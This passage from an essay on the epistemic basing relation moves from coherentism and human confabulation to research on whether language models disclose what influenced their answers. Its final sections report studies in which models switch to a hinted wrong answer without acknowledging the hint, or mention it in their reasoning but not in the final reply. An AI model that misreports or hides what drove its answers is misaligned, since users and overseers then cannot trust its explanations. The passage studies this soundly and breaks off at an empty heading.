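Print alone is insufficient to justify the conclusion, because without Polish the fingerprint might be months old, and without Lab the detective would have no reason to trust the match. Print is also non-redundant, because without it the other beliefs do not implicate the gardener. The whole system is sufficient to justify the conclusion but not necessary, since a different system that included a recording of the robbery could also have justified it. Print is therefore an INUS condition of the conclusion's justification. So are Polish, Errand and Lab, but Jazz is not, because the conclusion would be equally justified if the detective didn't know what music her sister likes.

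Kvanvig proposes that a belief is properly based when one of its causes is another belief that is an INUS condition of its justification. Suppose the detective believes the gardener is guilty because of Print. Her partner has all the same beliefs, but believes the gardener is guilty only because she dislikes his face. In court, both cite the fingerprint. Their belief systems give both of them propositional justification, but on Kvanvig's proposal only the detective's belief is justified, while her partner's is merely justifiable. A holist can therefore distinguish the real reason from one that is merely available, without requiring anyone to base a belief on everything she believes.

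Kvanvig denies that Print is a reason for the conclusion, which would turn his holistic coherentism into the linear kind. He argues that a reason must provide at least some justification, and that an INUS condition such as Print provides none by itself. On this view only the larger condition is a reason, so the detective speaks loosely when she calls the fingerprint her reason, but the theory stays within Pollock's definition of holism. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, treats experience similarly, as something a perceptual belief may need to be justified but that does not justify the belief to any degree by itself.

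The proposal has trouble when the detective has more evidence than she needs. Suppose a camera also recorded the robbery. Her system would still justify her conclusion if she lacked just one of Print and the recording. If the sufficient condition is her whole system, both are redundant, and she can't properly base her conclusion on either. It would be absurd for extra evidence to have this effect. The obvious repair is to let part of the system be the sufficient condition. Print is not redundant within the part made up of Print, Polish, Errand and Lab.

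Berker's definition of holistic coherentism permits this repair. A holist in his sense denies only that justification passes from one belief to another, so the coherence of a subsystem might justify a belief. Gibbs says in *Basing for the Bayesian* (2019) that BonJour considered a similar retreat in 2006, in response to Hilary Kornblith's version of the objection. The repaired theory no longer fits Pollock's definition of holism, which requires a relation to all of the person's beliefs. But it also avoids Pollock's objection, at least if people can base their beliefs on small subsystems.

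Requiring only one INUS condition to be among the causes of a belief also seems too weak. Suppose the partner never thinks about the fingerprint. She is outraged that a gardener went near the safe without permission, and her outrage convinces her that he is a thief. Errand is then both an INUS condition and a cause of her belief, but the belief still seems badly based. Kvanvig admits that he has no good theory of the basing relation. He needs one, either to require that more INUS conditions be causes or to exclude causes that work through outrage.

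### Theories of evidence inside the system

A reasoner's own views about evidence might also determine what her beliefs should be based on. Kvanvig describes a version of coherentism on which a person's system contains a theory of what is relevant to what, and a belief is properly based only if the best explanation of why she holds it conforms to that theory. The partner fails this test if she agrees that a man's face is no evidence of robbery, but she may pass if she sincerely thinks thieves have a certain look. A coherentist could object that her theory fits badly with other things she knows, such as how often people misjudge strangers. If it fits well with the rest of her system, though, this version gives no ground for criticising her.

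Kvanvig's other example is Bayesian. A Bayesian coherentist assigns degrees of belief to claims, requires them to obey the axioms of probability, and requires a person who learns something new to update by *conditionalisation*. This rule tells her to adopt as her new degree of belief in a claim the degree she previously gave it on the supposition of what she has now learned:

new P(guilty) = old P(guilty | Print).

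This is holistic, because a degree of belief is justified only if the entire set obeys the axioms, but it is not coherentism in BonJour's sense.

Suppose the detective knows that one of five people robbed the safe and gives each a probability of 0.2. She thinks that the laboratory would report the gardener's fingerprint with probability 0.9 if he did it and 0.025 if he did not. Her probability for his guilt given the report is then

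(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.025) = 0.9.

Learning that her sister dislikes jazz would leave her confidence at 0.2. Her system therefore already contains a theory of relevance, in the form of her conditional probabilities. If her confidence rises to 0.9 because of the gardener's face rather than the report, she has the right degree of belief on the wrong basis, even if she has read the report.

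Print comes close to being an INUS condition here too. Print and her background information together justify a probability of 0.9, but the background information alone does not. Other evidence could have had the same effect as Print. Kvanvig calls this "three-fourths of the way". The Bayesian only has to add that Print provides no justification by itself.

Gibbs thinks Bayesians still have a problem. Whether the detective may give the gardener's guilt a probability of 0.9 depends on her other degrees of belief; for example, she must give his innocence 0.1. Coherence therefore helps to justify each degree of belief, and Gibbs holds that a belief should be based on everything that helps to justify it. On the standard accounts of basing, nobody comes close to meeting this requirement, so a Bayesian who accepts those accounts could not say that a juror who convicts on the evidence does better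 than one who convicts because the defendant looks suspicious. Gibbs therefore adopts a different account of basing.

Kvanvig denies that a belief must be based on everything that helps justify it. This is plausible if coherence only rules out certain combinations of beliefs, since a belief can depend on the absence of conflicts without being based on it, as in Audi's comparison with the well. It is less clearly plausible for BonJour, who took coherence to be the source of justification. He would have to explain why a belief need not be based on its source of justification, when the foundationalist's beliefs normally are based on theirs.

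### How much of the system a belief must rest on

A detective's conclusion may depend on hundreds of beliefs, including beliefs about how fingerprints form, what safes are for and whether the housekeeper tells the truth. If removing any of these would undermine the conclusion, each is an INUS condition. The coherentist may then have to say that a justified belief must be based on a large part of the system, which is nearly as implausible as saying it must be based on the whole.

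Kvanvig replies that foundationalists have the same problem. Suppose Print is a reason to think that the gardener is guilty. The detective then hears that a technician mixed up some samples that day, which undermines the reason, and later learns that those samples came from another case, which restores it. She now has at least two reasons for her conclusion: Print alone, and Print together with the two facts about the technician. More doubts and answers could lengthen the list without limit. A foundationalist, like a coherentist, must say which of these reasons her belief should be based on.

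Kvanvig thinks that both sides have the same two options. They can pick out some of the conditions or reasons as relevant to basing, or require a belief to be based on all of them. He does not find the second option absurd, because forming a belief is complicated and much of what a person believes may have some influence on it. So the worry is not a special problem for coherentists, but this does not settle which option is right. The choice matters for the partner whose outrage convinces her of the gardener's guilt, because requiring all the INUS conditions would exclude her belief, while requiring only one would not.

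### Plantinga's description of coherentism

Plantinga thinks that critics are uncharitable when they accuse coherentists of reasoning in large circles. In *Coherentism* (1993), he asks whether going around the circle twice would give a belief twice as much *warrant*, his term for the positive standing that counts towards a belief being knowledge. He suggests that coherentists are instead proposing a new condition for a belief to be *properly basic*, which means that it has warrant without being based on other beliefs. On his reading, a belief is properly basic if and only if it coheres with the rest of what the person believes. Coherentism is then an unusual form of foundationalism, in which coherence makes a belief a foundation.

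He adds that only a *pure* coherentist holds that all warranted beliefs are basic. An impure coherentist can say that coherence is the original source of warrant and that basing sometimes passes it on. For example, someone's belief that Clyde is a horse with a quirky personality might get its warrant from coherence, and she might then base her belief that some horses have quirky personalities on her belief about Clyde.

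Kvanvig is bewildered by Plantinga's description of pure coherentism as the view that all warranted beliefs are basic. Plantinga also holds that anyone who explicitly infers one belief from another bases the first on the second. Together, these claims imply that no explicitly inferred belief is warranted. The detective would then lose her warrant by carefully inferring the gardener's guilt from the fingerprint, which no coherentist would accept.

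Kvanvig traces the problem to a confusion between propositional justification, which concerns what a person has good enough reason to believe, and doxastic justification, which concerns how she may hold her beliefs. The claim that coherence is the only source of justification is about propositional justification. It implies that coherent beliefs are properly basic, a claim about doxastic justification, only if something prevents coherentists from requiring beliefs to be properly based, and only Pollock's argument suggests that anything does. If Pollock is right, a holist has to say that a belief never loses its justification by being badly based. No belief then needs to be based on another to be justified, which is close to Plantinga's description. If Kvanvig has answered Pollock, the description loses this support.

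Even Pollock's argument would not quite establish it, because justified beliefs may sometimes be based on other beliefs even if they do not have to be. Berker finds a more limited truth in the comparison with foundationalism. When asked what makes a belief justified, a holist cites its coherence with other beliefs, and the questioning stops after one step. But when asked what supports the belief, what supports that, and so on, the holist never reaches a belief that supports others without needing support itself.

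### Coherence as something the reasoner recognises

Golovko accepts Pollock's demand for a basing relation that is at least partly causal, and tries to meet it by combining BonJour's theory with the causal-doxastic account of basing. On that account, a belief can be based on a reason because the person recognises the reason as a good one. Golovko suggests that, for BonJour, the person recognises that the belief belongs to her coherent set of beliefs. Her belief would be justified if she has made this connection, and merely justifiable if she has not.

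This looks like the route Pollock had already rejected because it would require people to have an unrealistic grasp of their whole belief systems. Golovko answers that BonJour never expected anyone to compare a belief with every possible rival. The question at hand determines which beliefs a person takes for granted, and her background knowledge limits the alternatives she has to consider. The detective may only need to see that the gardener's guilt fits the evidence about the safe better than the other four suspects' guilt does. The regress is harder to avoid. Golovko mostly treats recognizing coherence as part of a sufficient condition for basing, so some beliefs could be justified without it. But in the conclusion, Golovko also describes a belief about why the grounds are good as necessary for justification. If that belief is necessary and must itself be justified in the same way, the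 person needs another such belief to justify it, and so on.

Golovko's proposal also distinguishes people who appreciate their reasons from people who do not, which is a different distinction from the one between Anna and Barry. The doctor who diagnosed thyroid disease on a hunch can see that her diagnosis fits the blood results and everything else she believes. On Golovko's account, seeing this may be enough to justify her belief, even though the results had no effect on it. The account therefore need not distinguish the reason a belief is based on from a good reason that the person has merely noticed.

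### Lehrer and the case for dropping the requirement

The coherentist Keith Lehrer did not think the causes of a belief settle whether it is justified, so he could credit the superstitious lawyer with knowledge. Korcz's *Notes to The Epistemic Basing Relation* lists similar examples in Lehrer's books of 1974, 1990 and 2000. Golovko quotes a 1971 passage in which Lehrer contrasts people who want a theory of justification with people who construct theories about what goes on in a knower's head.

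This position fits Lehrer's account of coherence as the ability to answer objections. The lawyer can use the sound argument to answer objections whether or not it influenced him, and the doctor can answer a sceptical colleague by citing the blood results. Lehrer can therefore reject Pollock's assumption that basing is causal. Korcz notes that Bender and Davis's (1989) critique of holistic coherentism also relies on an explicitly causal account of basing, so Lehrer could answer it in the same way. The drawback is that Barry's belief becomes as justified as Anna's once he acknowledges that his results are excellent evidence.

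Silva, in *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?*, defends the more radical reply that a justified belief need not be based on a good reason. In one of his examples, Henry understands compelling arguments for evolution but stubbornly rejects it until a tarot reader tells him it is true. Silva suggests that the fault lies in Henry and that his belief may still be justified. He compares such people to an archer who thinks he is supposed to shoot animals, aims at a bird and hits the bullseye. The archer deserves no praise for the shot, even though it hit the right target.

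Silva accepts that Henry does not know that evolution is true, because tarot readings could easily have led him to a false belief. Pollock's objection then applies to knowledge as well. If knowledge requires a belief to be based on its source of justification, and coherence is the only source, hardly anyone knows anything. Silva replies, much as Kvanvig does, that a proper basis has to protect the believer from being right by accident, and that a reliable perceptual experience can do that even if it does not justify the belief.

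One of Plantinga's examples tests whether a coherentist can do without a basing requirement. Timothy, a young artist with a pathological admiration for Picasso, reads in a tabloid that Picasso was an alien. He concludes that he is an alien too, and his other beliefs cohere with this one. Plantinga judges that the belief has little or no warrant. A coherentist who drops the basing requirement can agree that Timothy lacks knowledge but seems committed to calling his belief justified. One who adopts a causal account of basing can say that Timothy holds the belief out of admiration and not because of the beliefs that cohere with it. However, this answer fails if those other beliefs later come to sustain his belief that he is an alien.

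Pollock's objection therefore does not show that coherentists must ignore the difference between an operative reason and a merely available one. They can require causal basing, but they cannot tell from coherence alone whether a belief meets that requirement. The table gives the verdict of each combination on the following case. A person states a good reason for a belief that coheres with her system, and she recognises that the reason supports it. But neither that reason nor any other belief that matters to the supported belief's justification produced or sustains it.

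| Version of coherentism | Further requirement | Verdict on her belief |
|---|---|---|
| Without basing, as Silva allows | None | Justified, though she may deserve no credit for it and may lack knowledge |
| With causal basing, as Kvanvig proposes | A belief that matters to its justification is among its causes | Merely justifiable |
| With doxastic basing, on Tolliver's account | She regards the reason as evidence, and it would raise her confidence if it were new to her | Justified if the reason would raise her confidence |
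| With causal-doxastic basing, as Golovko proposes | The reason causes the belief, or she recognises in a suitable way that it is a good one | Justified if her recognition comes from the reason and the belief themselves |

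## Reasons that people find after reaching a conclusion

Ruth interviews an applicant for a job and dislikes his accent as soon as he speaks. She concludes that he would do the job badly. When a colleague asks why, she says he has too little experience. If her dislike produced the conclusion and still sustains it, Ruth is *rationalising*. She is giving reasons for a conclusion that she reached on other grounds and that does not depend on those reasons.

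Rationalising differs from lying. If Ruth knows that her opinion rests on his accent but says that it rests on his inexperience, she lies about her reasons, even if he really is inexperienced. If she wrongly believes what she says about her reasons, she *confabulates*, meaning that she gives a false account of them without intending to deceive. She can also rationalise without saying anything false. She might admit that she disliked him at once and add that he is inexperienced anyway, while her opinion still rests on the dislike.

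But suppose Ruth feels uneasy about her first reaction and calls the applicant's former employers, who tell her that he struggled with similar work. If she would now change her mind if she learned that they had confused him with someone else, then her belief depends on this new and better reason. Mathematicians often guess a result long before they prove it, and we don't call the proof a rationalisation. A reason can come after the conclusion, as long as the conclusion has come to depend on it.

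A colleague listening to Ruth may be unable to tell which of these she is doing, and experiments suggest that Ruth may be unable to tell either.

### Explaining a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

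This result holds for the group, but it does not identify anyone whose choice depended on position, because some people who picked the pair on the right would have picked it wherever it lay. It is also unclear what the shoppers failed to notice. A shopper may know that the pair on the right seemed best to her without knowing that its position made it seem that way. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking experiment as evidence against introspection are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

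Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, not by observing what did. In another of their studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect that the others reported.

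On this theory, people's explanations of their reasons are true when the real cause is obvious, but only because they guessed well. A language model's explanation of its own answer might be the same kind of plausible guess.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, although nobody could reach one cord while holding the other. When someone was stuck, he casually set a cord swinging. The person then typically tied a weight to one cord and made it into a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even when Maier pressed people about how they had thought of the solution, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. He had shown some people a useless hint before swinging the cord, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of these people said the useless hint had helped and denied that the swinging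 cord had played any part.

These studies do not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in daily life. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose the situations in their own studies largely because they expected people to be wrong. They add that they were no better at predicting what would influence participants than the participants were at reporting it.

### Defending a choice one did not make

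Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false accounts of their reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed immediately in 46 of 354 switched trials (13%). Counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to at most 26%. Participants were no better at noticing a switch when the two faces were very different than when they were similar.

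Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Some cited a feature that only the wrong face had, so it cannot have produced their choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of switched choices and explanations of real ones. This result shows that a listener cannot rely on confidence or detail to tell whether someone is reporting the reason for her choice. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, on which people's explanations of their real choices are suspect too, but two explanations can sound alike and still have different origins.

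A participant may also accurately describe what she likes about the photograph in her hand. Her mistake is to give this as her reason for choosing it a few seconds earlier.

Researchers have found the same effect, known as *choice blindness*, with other kinds of choice. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the samples before asking them to taste or smell their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments.

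These are mostly choices where people have little at stake and few settled views. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) links confident confabulation with decisions for which a person has only weak internal evidence. If that is right, people may be less likely to confabulate about a conclusion they have thought through carefully.

### Reporting what one weighed

People can report their reasons much better when they have deliberately compared the options. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people to make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the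 weights they estimated from each person's choices.

A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between the reported and estimated weights, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without such participants, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of three common shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

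These results surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes, their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

If people merely guess at plausible causes of their choices, an observer who sees the same choices should guess just as accurately. Morris and colleagues showed each observer one participant's choices and paid them more for estimating the participant's weights accurately. The participants had received no such payment, but their reports were still more accurate, with average correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the participants knew something that the observers did not. This might have been general knowledge of their own tastes rather than direct awareness of how they chose, although people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

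The conditions favoured accuracy in some ways, because participants knew from the start that they should attend to how they made their choices, and the table listed every attribute. Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not explain why.

The findings about homes and stockings are compatible. People regard a home's size as a reason to rent it, but nobody regards lying on the right as a reason to think that stockings are well made. A person can correctly report the considerations she weighed and still miss an influence she would never have counted as one. Ruth may correctly report that the applicant's inexperience mattered to her but be mistaken in denying that his accent did too.

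BonJour's presumption that people are roughly right about their own beliefs is consistent with the stockings experiment, since the shoppers knew which pair they thought best. It is harder to reconcile with the people who defended a photograph they had not chosen.

### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones, then gave them invented scores, assigned at random. Even after the researchers told them this, students who had received high scores rated their own ability higher than students with low scores rated theirs. The difference generally disappeared only when the researchers also described how people cling to discredited impressions.

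In 1980, Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave people case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. People went on believing in the connection after learning that the cases were fictitious. The results suggest that this was partly because they had formed explanations for the connection. Someone who has worked out why risk-takers should make good firefighters still has that explanation after the case histories are discredited. A reason that she found after reaching her conclusion can then become an operative ground for it.

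Gilbert Harman appealed to experiments on discredited evidence in *Change in View* (1986). According to Doyle's *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (1992), Harman took them to show that people do not keep track of which beliefs justify which, so they cannot tell when new evidence undermines their original basis for a belief.

Harman used this claim to argue against what he called the *foundations theory* of belief change, an argument that Feldman (1989) summarises in a review of the book. The theory requires people to keep track of their original justifications and to give up any belief for which they no longer have an adequate one. But people generally cannot remember their justifications. For example, most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia cannot remember how they came to believe it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The theory therefore implies that people should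 abandon most of their beliefs, which is implausible. Harman also thought that people should not try to remember their justifications, because doing so would clutter their minds with information they do not need.

Harman preferred a *coherence theory*, on which people should abandon a belief only if they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. The theory rests on what he called the principle of conservatism, that a person is justified in continuing to accept something unless she has a special reason not to. When people have to change their minds, they should make the smallest change that restores coherence. For Harman, coherence depends mainly on how well a person's beliefs explain one another.

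The argument is not an objection to foundationalism itself, because a foundationalist doesn't have to require that people remember how they first formed a belief.

The experiments also support Harman less clearly than they might seem to. The students who judged suicide notes had little time to forget their scores, and they had just heard a special reason to distrust them. They may not have noticed that their opinion of themselves depended on the scores, as Harman's diagnosis suggests. But they may instead have found other support for that opinion, such as an explanation of why they would be good at the task.

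Feldman's main objection is that Harman overlooks an obvious alternative: people often acquire a new justification for a belief after losing the original one. Feldman no longer knew what had first justified his belief that Mario Cuomo was the governor of New York. But he had a current justification, because he knew that he was generally right about who prominent politicians were and that nobody had recently corrected him about the governor. By contrast, suppose he believes that next Sunday, the day of a family picnic, will be sunny, but has no forecast to rely on and no grounds for trusting his memory on the subject. The belief seems unjustified, yet Harman's theory lets him keep it because he does not believe that his reasons for it are bad.

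This objection is strong because it protects the ordinary beliefs that Harman wanted to protect, but not the belief about the picnic. A coherentist about justification can also accept it, since Feldman's other beliefs support his belief about the governor.

Ruth's case raises a similar problem. Suppose that a year later she has forgotten the interview and remembers only her conclusion that the applicant would be bad at the job. Under Harman's theory, she may keep this belief until she has a special reason to doubt it, such as discovering that it came from her dislike of an accent. Until then, her position under the theory is the same as that of someone who once had excellent evidence and has forgotten it.

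A defender of conservatism could say that the lack of any past sign that a belief is false is a reason to keep it. Doyle points out that a foundations theory could include reasons of this kind. Poston goes further and holds that believing something gives the belief some merit. This would supply the initial credibility that a belief needs before coherence can make it more probable. But Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation* objects that this view seems to let someone cite her belief that the cat is on the mat as her reason for believing it. Ruth's conclusion would likewise gain some merit just because she reached it.

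Harman's point about clutter also depends on the limits of human memory. Doyle, a computer scientist, had designed a program that records the reasons for each item of information it stores and drops an item once every non-circular argument for it has failed. With the simplest kind of reason, update time grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Doyle adds that a system can record reasons without always using them to revise its beliefs or making them available when it reports its reasons. So a good record of reasons would not by itself guarantee that a reasoner's beliefs depend on those reasons or that its reports are accurate.

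### Standing by a reason

The experiments treat a stated reason as a report, which is accurate if the reason influenced the person. But people who offer a reason usually also commit themselves to defending it. It would be strange for Ruth to say that she believes the applicant is unsuitable because he is inexperienced, and then add that she has no view on whether inexperience makes anyone unsuitable.

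Adam Leite built a theory of justification on this idea in 2004. He argued against the common view, which Audi shares, that a person can be justified in believing something without being able to justify it. Leite's *What the Basing Relation can Teach Us About the Theory of Justification* argues that this view needs the basing relation to explain who is justified, but prevents the relation from explaining this. Leite instead links basing to a person's commitments, and so to what she does when she deliberates or defends a belief to others. On this account, sincerely offering a reason and standing by it can make it the reason for which she believes, even if it did not originally produce her belief.

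Young children, who cannot defend their beliefs, are a problem for this theory, as they are for BonJour's. So are people who would keep a belief even if someone refuted the reason they gave for it.

Suppose that Ruth sincerely cites the applicant's inexperience, and her colleague shows her that the applicant has done the same job for ten years. Ruth accepts this but says that he would not fit in with the team. If that reason failed too, she would look for another. A person can reasonably keep a belief after losing one reason for it if she has another good reason, but Ruth would keep hers even if she had no good reason left.

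Leite could say that inexperience was Ruth's reason until her colleague refuted it, and that she then became irrational by keeping the belief. But it is hard to accept the implication that, before the conversation, her belief was based on the applicant's inexperience just as much as the belief of an interviewer who had decided for that reason and would have changed her mind once it was refuted.

Leite could instead say that Ruth never stood by the reason, because standing by a reason includes being prepared to reconsider if it fails. This answer fits a later paper, in which he counts rationalisation as a form of irrationality and says that a responsible believer must be suitably sensitive to the relevant parts of her background view of the world. But then sincerity is not enough to make a reason hers, because Ruth may sincerely but wrongly think that she would reconsider. Whether she would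 reconsider depends on what sustains her belief, so this version of the theory comes close to a causal one.

Leite's account is most plausible when offering a reason changes what the belief depends on. After telling her colleague that experience is what matters, Ruth might feel bound to check the applicant's record and accept what she finds. Her stated reason would then become an operative ground. The firefighter study suggests that explaining a belief can affect what sustains it, but there the explanations seem to have helped people keep a belief after losing their evidence for it.

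## Whether a language model reports what influenced its answer

To test whether a language model reports what influenced its answer, researchers ask it the same question with and without a suspected influence, see whether the answer changes, and check whether its reasoning mentions the influence. Ruth can't be tested this way, because she would remember the first interview when she met the same applicant again without his accent.

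### What a model believes and what produces its answers

*Are language models rational?* (2024) finds it too simple to conclude that language models know things, and therefore believe them, because they correctly answer many questions about the world. Even if a model has internal states that represent Paris as the capital of France, those states might not be beliefs. People represent many things they do not believe, for example when they imagine them. A belief differs from these other representations because it is defective if it is false.

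Eric Schwitzgebel's behavioural test, quoted in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), counts a model as believing a claim if it consistently produces that claim, or text that agrees with it, when asked about it directly. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) instead proposes criteria for the model's internal representations. To count as belief-like, a representation should be accurate, cohere with others, work uniformly across subjects, and play a part in what the model does.

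Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, define a belief more loosely, as a representation that arises in response to the prompt and guides the reply. In one kind of prompt, they told a model that the capital of France is New York and then asked for the capital. To measure how strongly the model represented each city, they took numbers it had computed while reasoning, copied them into a separate run, had the model write a description from them, and checked which city the description mentioned. Google's Gemma-3 27B usually represented the true answer more strongly when the prompt contained only the question, and the false one more strongly when the prompt also asserted it. Attributing the false claim to Encyclopaedia Britannica strengthened its representation more than attributing it to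 an anonymous Reddit post. By artificially amplifying one representation, the researchers could steer the answer towards it in 67% to 85% of cases.

These representations influence answers, but a representation of New York that guides the reply only because the user mentioned New York is not a belief in the ordinary sense. We can ask what produced an answer without settling this dispute, because a user's remark can be the operative ground of an answer whether or not the model believes it.

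### Four requirements for faithful reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. They divide faithfulness into four requirements. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm.

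- *Causal relevance*: each written step makes a difference. If the model would still answer 30 cm after someone replaced a step with its negation, that step is irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence*: the answer depends on the written reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false remark that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, and the model copies this total and answers 32 cm. Its earlier steps are correct, but they are not why it gave that answer.
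- *Completeness*: the reasoning discloses every critical cause. The model that answers 32 cm also fails here if it does not mention the remark. It does not have to report every internal calculation.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning follows the relevant standards, such as those of logic.

Soundness does not fit well with the other three requirements, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. For this reason, Barez and colleagues say that soundness is "not a strict requirement", but they also call the four requirements "jointly necessary". It is clearer to treat soundness as a separate merit.

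The basing relation links a belief to the reasons it is actually held for, and a report is faithful if it describes those reasons accurately. A model that diagnoses thyroid disease because the user suggested it, and says so, gives a faithful report of a poor ground. Wiley, who wrongly thinks he saw the roadrunner clearly, has good grounds for his belief but misreports them.

For a chain of thought, the two notions partly overlap. Causal relevance and causal dependence require the written steps to help produce the answer, much as a causal theory of basing requires a reason to help produce or sustain a belief. Completeness concerns only what the text reports. An explanation written after the answer can't help produce it, so the first two requirements can sensibly apply only to the process the explanation describes.

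### The hint test

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from a simple experiment. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, with 498 multiple-choice questions. It has four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer, say C.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, say B.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to B.
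4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint as a factor in its answer.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the remaining cases that pass the last step. The third step removes cases where the model ignored the hint, since there is then no influence to disclose. The filter is imperfect because a model that was already about as likely to answer B as C might have switched without the hint. Young made this less likely by choosing settings that keep a model's output as repeatable as possible.

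Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position, then asked a new question. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning, and they justified the wrong answers in detail.

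In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%.

Young found higher rates of acknowledgment. The 12 models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times in response to five kinds of written hint, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. The table gives the rate for each kind of hint according to two classifiers. One was the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and the other searched for telltale phrases and passed any reasoning without them to a panel of three language models.

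| What the hint says | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
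| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models were most likely to acknowledge hints that suggested cheating and least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to an expert or to the model's own consistency. The second group is more worrying in ordinary use because users often tell a model what they or an expert think.

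In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final replies did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its replies. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but the difference alone doesn't show this, because a final reply is usually a short summary that leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the replies will miss most of what the reasoning discloses about the hint.

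### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons for the difference: the hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since the earlier study, and the classifier counted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement.

The choice of classifier alone can make a large difference to the measured faithfulness rate. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases. The rate was 74.4% with the phrase search alone, 82.6% with the phrase search and panel, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier. The ranking of the models also changed. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, at 68.3%.

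The classifiers disagreed most about the Stanford professor hint. In 883 cases, the phrase search and panel counted the hint as acknowledged and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened only twice. A model might write that the professor favours B, go through the chemistry, and conclude that B is right. This mentions the hint but presents the chemistry as the reason. A phrase search will count it as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge will do so only if the text says that the conclusion depends on the hint.

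The stricter standard is closer to what faithfulness requires, but it is harder to apply because the text may not make clear what the model is relying on. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without a description of the classifier. Still, in more than one case in six, even the most lenient of the three classifiers found no acknowledgement.

### Newer models and less obvious influences

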